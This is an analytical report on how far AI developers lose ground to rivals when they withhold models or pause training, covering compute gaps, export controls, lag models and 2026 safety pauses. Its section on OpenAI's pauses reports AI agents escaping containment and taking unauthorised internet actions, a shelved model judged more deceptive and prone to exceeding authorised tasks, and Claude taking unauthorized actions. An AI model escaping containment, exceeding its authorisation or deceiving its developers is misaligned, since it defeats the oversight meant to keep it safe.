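In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 fits that forecast, but DeepSeek still matched o1 on mathematics and programming in about four months. When a developer withholds details, rivals still learn the most valuable information, that the model works, from its release or even its announcement.

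Keeping a model's existence secret slows followers more. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, and Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. If OpenAI had never published its work on GPT-3 and the benefits of scale, Cottier estimates that another developer would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. A company that sells its best model can't keep that model's existence secret for long.

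A leader that stops training new models has no new results for rivals to copy. Followers can still learn what is already known, but then they have to find the next step themselves. Cottier's figure of six months gives a rough idea of how long that might take for an advance as large as GPT-3, though more developers are now looking for such advances and each attempt costs much more.

If the leader pauses for six weeks and then continues as before, its next result arrives six weeks late. A follower waiting for that result loses at most six weeks, and less if it finds the method itself or learns it from another leading company that kept working.

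## Can a follower with far less compute keep up, and does AI-run research change that?

A follower that has learned the leader's methods still needs chips to use them, and the leader has far more. So far, having less compute has delayed followers by months but hasn't stopped them from reaching each new level. AI-run research could change this, because a developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

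### How large the compute gap is

The size of the compute gap between American and Chinese developers depends on which Chinese company one picks. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. But those are two of the smaller Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft's capital spending on AI in 2025 was about $80 billion, four and a half times as much. These budgets also pay for cloud services and ordinary products, so they are only a rough guide to the compute behind any one model.

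Estimates for whole countries vary too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, gives roughly 7 to 1, and Parrack gives 9 to 1. Analysts have to guess how many chips smugglers have brought into China and decide which country to credit with a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

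A national total includes chips that never train a frontier model, and several leading developers share America's chips. Parrack therefore uses a much smaller ratio, about 3.5 to 1, to compare a leading American developer with its Chinese counterpart. This ratio matters more for who builds the best model, but how much AI each country can put to work depends more on the national ratio.

The national ratio would also matter if a government pooled its companies' chips. Parrack considers the possibility that China does this and the United States can't. If four American companies shared nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

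### What a follower needs compute for

Experiments use most of a developer's research compute, so a developer with few chips tests fewer ideas and tests them on smaller models. Scarcity can also make researchers more inventive. Epoch AI gives the example of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, which needs less compute. It also suggests that compute-poor developers may take more risks because they lose less when a run fails. But the largest advances of recent years, including reasoning models and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate more than those with more.

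Training takes time even when the follower knows exactly what to do:

training time = operations required / operations the chips perform per day

If a leader's run takes 90 days, a follower with a third as many equally good chips needs 270 days for the same run, unless it finds a more efficient method or settles for a smaller model. Epoch AI's figure for a new run is three months, so a follower that starts pretraining on the day of the leader's release can hardly catch up in less time.

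That minimum lag does not always apply, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release, so Moonshot must have either started before it saw the model it matched or improved a base model it already had, as DeepSeek did with R1. The minimum applies when an advance needs a new base model and the follower did not anticipate the advance.

Serving users also takes chips, and paying users bring in money for the next model. Developers of open-weight models can leave much of the serving to others. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American cloud companies whose infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. This arrangement frees the developer's own chips for research, though the developer may earn little from users who get the model elsewhere.

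A national chip shortage does less damage to a country's best model than to the rest of its AI industry, partly because developers also need chips to serve users. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a determined follower can gather enough chips for one good training run.

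### Why a compute gap produces a lag

A follower can reach an old level of capability with fewer chips because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper attributes falling costs to two trends. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years, which is close to the actual factor of 200.

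The Modern War Institute at West Point estimates that better algorithms improve AI in general roughly threefold a year. Cheaper computing brings the total close to the fourfold yearly drop in cost that Amodei described.

Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, which also helps the leader.

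To see how the two effects work together, suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each model and a follower spends $100 million. At first, only the leader can afford a model at capability level X, which costs $1 billion. If costs fall fourfold a year, X costs $250 million after one year and $100 million after about 20 months, when the follower can afford it. The follower is still about 20 months behind, because the leader's $1 billion now buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

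If both developers keep their budgets constant, the lag in this model is

lag in months = 12 × ln(budget ratio) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

Distillation and copied methods shorten the follower's lag by reducing what it must spend to catch up. The table compares a follower that gets no such help with one that needs only a third of the usual compute. Costs are assumed to fall fourfold a year in both cases.

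| Leader's budget compared with the follower's | Lag without help | Lag if the follower needs a third of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 11 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | 20 months | 10 months |

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which falls between the two figures in the last column. This is only weak support for the lag model, because almost any measured lag would fit with a different budget ratio or saving from copying. The lag model is more useful for showing what changes the lag. The lag stays constant as long as the budget ratio does, however large that ratio is. If the ratio doubles, the lag grows by six months, regardless of any fixed saving from copying.

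Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader loses its advantage when there is nothing left to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute helps little and everyone can catch up. A leader that stops voluntarily puts itself in a similar position. Its own performance stands still while the access effect continues to lower the cost for followers to match it. But that cost may fall more slowly during the pause, because some of the research that lowers it comes from the leader.

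### Whether the gap will widen

In practice, budgets have grown. Spending by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and Pilz and colleagues found that the largest investors accounted for most of the growth. Followers' budgets grew too. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had probably not changed much, and that this was why the lag had not either. It called this a weak guess. It has little data on total budgets, and the compute gap for the largest single training runs had grown somewhat.

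Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, is more pessimistic about China's position and has said the truth "may be that the gap is actually widening". Heim, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though China would still have far less total compute. That did not happen on the ECI, where no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. But Heim was right that a country with far less compute could stay close.

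American export controls are the main reason to expect a wider gap. They restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and foreign chip factories. Chinese developers have got around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and obtaining chips made for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

The last of these was the largest leak for a time. Heim reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, for a company secretly buying for Huawei. The dies gave China about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips at the time were only in the tens of thousands.

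Later estimates of smuggling are far higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have ended up in China. Part of its evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some mismatch is normal because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sends them. The figures also include ordinary servers that China may legally buy. But the servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, as expected for AI servers. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but weaker evidence for the exact amount.

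In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third-country data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. The rule took effect on November 19.

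Supplies were already tightening. Nvidia had required its overseas cloud partners to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers, and black-market prices for a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the chip controls. If Sun is right, earlier shortages must have caused most of these problems, because the new rule had been in force for only about a week.

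China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two shortfalls in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project also expects SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, when the group thinks AI research is most likely to accelerate sharply.

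A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Heim estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy and be harder to engineer. Even so, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese developers are experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier stages of training.

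Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much policy could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, the American government lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

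| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group expects something between the two. It also estimates that strict controls would double the 2027 ratio between countries, from 6 to 12. By the formula above, that would eventually add about six months to the lag if the ratio between developers also doubled. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, which is at most two months more than the measured average of seven. Either way, the effect will take time to show, because models released in early 2027 will have been trained largely on chips that their developers could already use before the November rule.

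*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled compute alongside distillation among the Chinese capabilities that derive from the United States. If the leader pauses, its rivals get no better model to distil, but they can keep using the chips they have already acquired.

### When AI does the research

A developer with more chips can run more experiments and, as AI takes over more of the research, more AI researchers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI's speed-up of research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that it could soon widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

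Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times the compute of its rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't divide all their work into parts that run at the same time. Two teams may try the same idea, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. One can write this as

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^λ

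where λ measures how well research divides. A value of 1 would mean that twice the compute doubles the speed, and 0 would mean that extra compute makes no difference. Parrack's figures imply a λ of about 0.5, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. The result depends a good deal on this number. With a λ of 0.3 the leader would be about 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7 about 2.4 times.

Suppose a leader is five months ahead of a follower moving at the same speed, and then speeds up to 1.9 times the follower's pace. In the next six months, the leader does work that would take the follower 11.4 months. The follower does six months' work in that time, so it now needs 10.4 months to reach the leader's new position, more than twice as long as before.

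The usual backward-looking measurements would barely show the change. At the end of those six months, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed about five and a half months earlier, compared with five months originally. A steady measured lag is therefore weak evidence that the follower is keeping up if the leader's research has only recently sped up.

Over several years, though, a leader working at 1.9 times the follower's pace would increase the measured lag by nearly 11 months of the follower's work each year. Leading American developers have had much more compute than Chinese ones since at least 2023, but the lag has not grown nearly that fast. One explanation is that people did most of the research, so extra chips sped it up less than Parrack's estimate assumes they will in the future. Another is that followers compensated by copying. If copying is most of the explanation, AI-run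 research might lengthen the lead only modestly, unless the leader also keeps its results and best models to itself.

Bottlenecks could limit the leader's gain as well. AI researchers take up chips that could otherwise run experiments, and a company with a thousand extra AI researchers still has to wait for a three-month training run to end. Some improvements also have large benefits only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. AI researchers that can test ideas only on small models might miss such a design.

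Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a runaway acceleration driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure the progress of their algorithms every few months, and their compute hardly grows in that time, so little of the progress they measure would come from larger runs. This argument relies on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. Whatever its effect on acceleration, a method that works only at large scale helps the leader more than a follower that lacks the compute for large runs.

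Data may be a tighter limit. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. When good data is scarce, extra compute helps the leader less, so followers can get closer. But better algorithms can learn more from the same data, and AI-run research might find them. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but it requires many tasks with checkable answers.

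Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what happens if models come to build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and others see it as another step in normal development and warn that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. The two sides disagree partly about how large λ is and how soon bottlenecks would slow progress, and no published measurement settles either question.

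### What delay costs, and what it leaves intact

If AI-run research speeds up progress, a delay of the same length will set a developer back further. The highest ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month, so a one-month delay today leaves a developer a little over one point lower than it would have been. If the pace doubles every six months, then after a year the frontier will be rising by 4.7 points a month, and a developer running one month late will be more than four points lower than it would have been.

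The timing of a slowdown therefore matters as well as its length. A leader that pauses for a month early in such an acceleration initially loses less capability than one that pauses later. But an early pause also delays all later progress, so the gap between the leader's capability and what it would have been without the pause grows as progress speeds up.

A paused leader still has its chips, though. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can earn money from them during the slowdown and return them to research afterwards.

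If Parrack's estimate holds, those chips also let the leader regain the lead it loses during a pause. If a leader five months ahead stops for two months, its lead falls to three. When it resumes at 1.9 times the follower's pace, it gains 0.9 months of the follower's work each month, so its lead is back to five months after a little over two months. If both moved at the same speed after the pause, the leader would never recover those two months. The leader could also slow down without stopping completely. With 3.5 times the follower's compute, it could match the follower's research speed using about 29% of its chips.

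A national advantage in compute survives a slowdown in the same way. Parrack illustrates this with the 9-to-1 ratio. If China used half of its one unit of compute for research and the United States used the same amount, China would have 0.5 units left and the United States 8.5. The United States could then run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better than China's.

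These calculations assume that the compute ratio holds during the slowdown. If the controls failed, or if American companies bought fewer chips because they were doing less research, the leader would have a smaller compute advantage when it resumed. Parrack's figure of 1.9 also applies only while the two sides' models are equally capable. A follower that overtook the leader during a long pause would have fewer AI researchers, but better ones, and the leader's extra chips might not be enough to regain the lead.

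## What happened when leading developers held models back or stopped training?

A developer that pauses keeps its chips and may later regain part of its lead, but how much it regains depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Past cases provide a rough test. Since 2019, leading developers have withheld several finished models from the public, and rivals often released something comparable before the hold ended. Most of these developers stayed at or near the frontier because their research continued. Pauses in training are newer. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026, but so briefly that public test scores could hardly have shown a loss.

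### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. It described the model in a paper but released only a version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI said it held back the full model out of concern over "malicious applications", such as fake news and spam (quoted in *OpenAI paces the frontier*). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

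On August 20, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

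OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 kept a model of this kind out of general use for about six months. OpenAI lost little ground, because its research continued. Nvidia trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, but OpenAI regained the lead by May 2020 with GPT-3. DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3.

GPT-2 was unusually easy to copy because OpenAI had published its design and two graduates could afford the compute. If a developer held back a frontier model today, fewer groups would be able to copy it, but they would be much better funded.

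### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google held its chatbots back for longer and lost more. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which they judged better at open-ended conversation than any other chatbot. In May 2021 the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA. Google's managers worried that false or offensive answers could damage a company people rely on for accurate search results. Until ChatGPT appeared, Google had let only a limited group try a restricted version of LaMDA.

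OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC. Google nevertheless opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release, on March 21, 2023. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind Bard.

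Google took between 20 months and three years from ChatGPT's release to regain the frontier, depending on the measure. Gemini Ultra, released in February 2024, was roughly level with the original GPT-4, by then 11 months old. In August 2024 a test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models. On the ECI, Google was at the frontier by November 2025 at the latest, with Gemini 3 Pro.

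Google's decision to hold back its chatbot explains only part of OpenAI's lead. Google continued its research on language models, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and did better on most tests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, before ChatGPT existed, so an earlier Google chatbot would not have prevented GPT-4's lead.

Google clearly lost users and researchers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind Meena and LaMDA, failed to persuade the company to release a chatbot. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back. Google may also have lost urgency, since it did not merge its two main AI laboratories until April 2023, after ChatGPT's success.

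Anthropic also chose to hold back its first Claude model, which it finished training in the summer of 2022 and did not release until March 2023. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he does not say how large the loss was.

### Sora and Kling

OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, on February 15, 2024. Its sample videos ran for up to a minute and were far more coherent than anything the public could make at the time. OpenAI first gave access to safety testers and selected artists, then released Sora to the public on December 9, almost ten months after the demonstration.

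OpenAI held the model back only partly for safety reasons. In October, its product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to improve the model, prevent impersonation and other harms, and find enough compute. The shortage of compute might have delayed the release even without safety concerns.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, released Kling on June 6, 112 days after the Sora demonstration. Kling could make videos up to two minutes long, and people could use it six months before Sora came out. Two American start-ups, Luma and Runway, announced strong video models in the same month as Kling. When Sora came out, it was one of several good models. A week later, Google announced Veo 2, which Google's own raters preferred to Sora.

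OpenAI had published an outline of Sora's design along with the sample videos, and Kuaishou described a similar design for Kling. Kuaishou had probably started work on Kling before the demonstration, because less than four months is a short time to build such a model from scratch. But every competitor could see from the demonstration which approach worked and how well, while OpenAI gained no customers from it.

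### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, 63 days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with about the same ability and stronger safeguards.

OpenAI was closest behind. It released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 16 days after the announcement, and the model's ECI score is roughly equal to the estimate for Mythos Preview. OpenAI then had the leading public model for 47 days, until Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro.

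Chinese developers took much longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, scored about four points below the estimate for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed it, had probably reached that level by November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, 211 days after Anthropic's announcement. Neither comparison is specific to hacking, the ability that worried Anthropic. In October, GLM-5.3 was still at least six months behind in hacking.

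The restriction gave the selected organisations about two weeks to fix flaws before OpenAI released a comparable model, and about seven months before anyone could download one. A restriction can therefore remain useful against some users long after it stops giving the developer a commercial advantage.

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

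This 19-day withdrawal affected rivals the way a release hold would. OpenAI could not take full advantage of it because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Kimi K3, announced two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, was still about five months behind the frontier on the ECI, a typical lag.

### How soon rivals filled the gap

| Model held back | First shown or announced | General release | First comparable release by a rival | Days from announcement to rival |
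|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's replication, August 22, 2019 | 189 |
| LaMDA | May 18, 2021 | March 21, 2023 (as Bard) | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | 561 |
| Sora | February 15, 2024 | December 9, 2024 | Kling, June 6, 2024 | 112 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (as Claude Fable 5) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | 16 |

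The last column does not show a trend, because "comparable" means something different in each row. Gokaslan and Cohen deliberately copied GPT-2, while OpenAI had almost certainly finished most of its work on GPT-5.5 Pro before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The table also leaves out cases where no rival released a comparable model while the leader held its own back. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for seven months after finishing it, and no rival released a comparable model in that time. The first comparable Chinese model came out in May 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI had not announced GPT-4 before releasing it, whereas the developers of all four models in the table had shown or described them. This fits Cottier's finding that not knowing a model exists slows followers more than lacking its details.

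### OpenAI's training pauses

Between July and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions on the internet. In response, OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training.

The first stop began after OpenAI discovered the most serious incident on July 20. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which often requires a model to write and run code, on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this pause to late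 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mentioned a pause by July 30, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. So it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of other jobs on hold after the two weeks ended. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first. The August statement does not mention any halt to pretraining.

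OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system will keep using extra compute after the pause. The company estimates that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, monitored work that used to take ten weeks would take twelve, a delay as long as the original pause. This is an upper limit, because running models is only part of the work and OpenAI can buy more chips, but it suggests that permanent safeguards could slow a developer more than a short halt.

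The second stop followed another escape on September 20. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, said that "all inference for our most capable models" would remain stopped until the company had secured its systems further. Inference means running a model, so the halt affected both testing and reinforcement learning. OpenAI promised that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the security gap and attack its own defences to look for others. The halt lasted 11 days. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger containment with which the company was resuming frontier training.

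OpenAI also shelved a model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

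Shelving a model costs more than delaying its release, because the developer may never earn anything from the finished work. But the developer's researchers keep what they learned, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Where OpenAI stood before and after

OpenAI was not clearly ahead when it first stopped training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI on June 9. By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then held the highest ECI score until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on November 9. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

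On these scores, OpenAI's standing was at least as good after its pauses as before. But OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Both can be true, because the scores are too imprecise to show a loss this small. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the ECI's long-run pace of 14 points a year, a developer that made no progress for 25 days would end up about one point lower than otherwise. Even at the faster pace between June and November 2026, it would lose less than two points, and a model's score can shift by that much when new test results come in.

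For developers competing for the lead, however, 25 days is a long time, because the top place on the ECI has changed after as little as 23 days. A delay that long could decide which company is selling the best model when a large customer chooses a supplier. OpenAI also did not make its planned October release. If it had, it might have stayed ahead of Anthropic in November.

GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't show that the first pause was harmless either. Astra was already one of OpenAI's "upcoming models" when the company described the pause in August, so OpenAI had probably done much of the training beforehand. Altman had implied that the pause might not affect Astra's release, according to *OpenAI paces the frontier*. OpenAI meant the run it kept on hold to be its largest, and outsiders can't tell what it would have produced or how much other research made up for the delay.

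OpenAI has some reason to stress the drawbacks. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were arguing for shared safety standards, partly so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, as 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Altman had been more relaxed in September, when he said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

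Another weakness of the comparison with Anthropic is that Anthropic had slowed down too. After three incidents of its own, which it disclosed in July, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of these training tasks were still on hold at the start of September. Because OpenAI's nearest rival had also lost time, OpenAI's record is little evidence of what would happen to a leader that paused alone.

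Chinese developers might have gained from the American pauses. On the Progress Index, Moonshot was 31 days less behind the frontier when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November than when it published those of Kimi K3 in July. It is probably a coincidence that this is close to the length of OpenAI's two pauses, because the frontier had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level around the beginning of September, before OpenAI's second pause, and the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched was one of Anthropic's.

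### Anthropic's delay

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not forced by an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) quotes him as saying "we will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

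Over the preceding months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security, with no date for their return. It is now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas. These transfers could slow Anthropic's research for longer than the postponed run does, because the people who would develop the next methods are doing other work. They could also speed up the safety work that has to be finished before pretraining starts.

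Along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Rojas reports more specifically that the programs that detect misuse had to improve first. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it ran more tests. None of this affected models already on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2.

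Lotz reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new model to help with capabilities research. The wait applies each time the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and staff may still study the model during the wait.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 on November 9, which is a new version about every 76 days. If each counted as an advance, the two-week rule would keep the newest model out of capabilities research roughly 18% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model during those two weeks, so they would lose only the difference between the two. The rule therefore slows research little when successive models are similar, and more when each is much better at research than the last.

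It is harder to estimate how much time Anthropic will lose by postponing the run, partly because outsiders don't know what it would otherwise have done with that time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining another model and be moving on to post-training as usual. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably speak out. Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller projects to recover only part of the delay, while Lifland's estimate of two to three days implies that they will recover most of it.

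Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, so investors did not treat it as a serious loss. But the company had been public for only 11 days, and its share price had been moving sharply for other reasons.

OpenAI is the rival best placed to benefit, since its latest model matched Anthropic's before the delay became public. But OpenAI had lost several weeks that summer and autumn, so Anthropic's delay may only offset that lost time.

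No test can settle this yet. If pretraining starts in mid-January and takes as long as GPT-4's did, it will finish in the second half of April 2027, and Anthropic will then have to refine and test the model. Until then, Anthropic's scores will come from models it began pretraining before the delay.

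## How much lead would a slowdown of a given length forfeit?

Nobody can yet measure how much of its lead Anthropic will lose by delaying, but a simple model gives a sense of scale. In the model, a leader that makes no progress for six weeks loses about a fifth of its lead over the best open-weight models. If it stops for six months, it loses between 58% and 88%, depending on how much followers rely on the leader's work. The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, and is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

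### If followers do not need the leader

The model starts with a capability gap, G, of 8 points on the ECI, the average gap that Epoch AI measured between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026. At full speed, the leader gains g = 14 points a year, the frontier's long-run pace. The leader runs at a share s of full speed. When s is 0, its progress stops completely, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever done.

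Suppose that the follower also gains 14 points a year, whatever the leader does. The gap then shrinks at a rate of

(1 − s) × g points a year

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by 14 points a year, so the follower closes the 8-point gap in 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months. If the leader runs at half speed, catching up takes 13.7 months. A six-week stop reduces the lead by 14 × 42/365 = 1.6 points, to 6.4.

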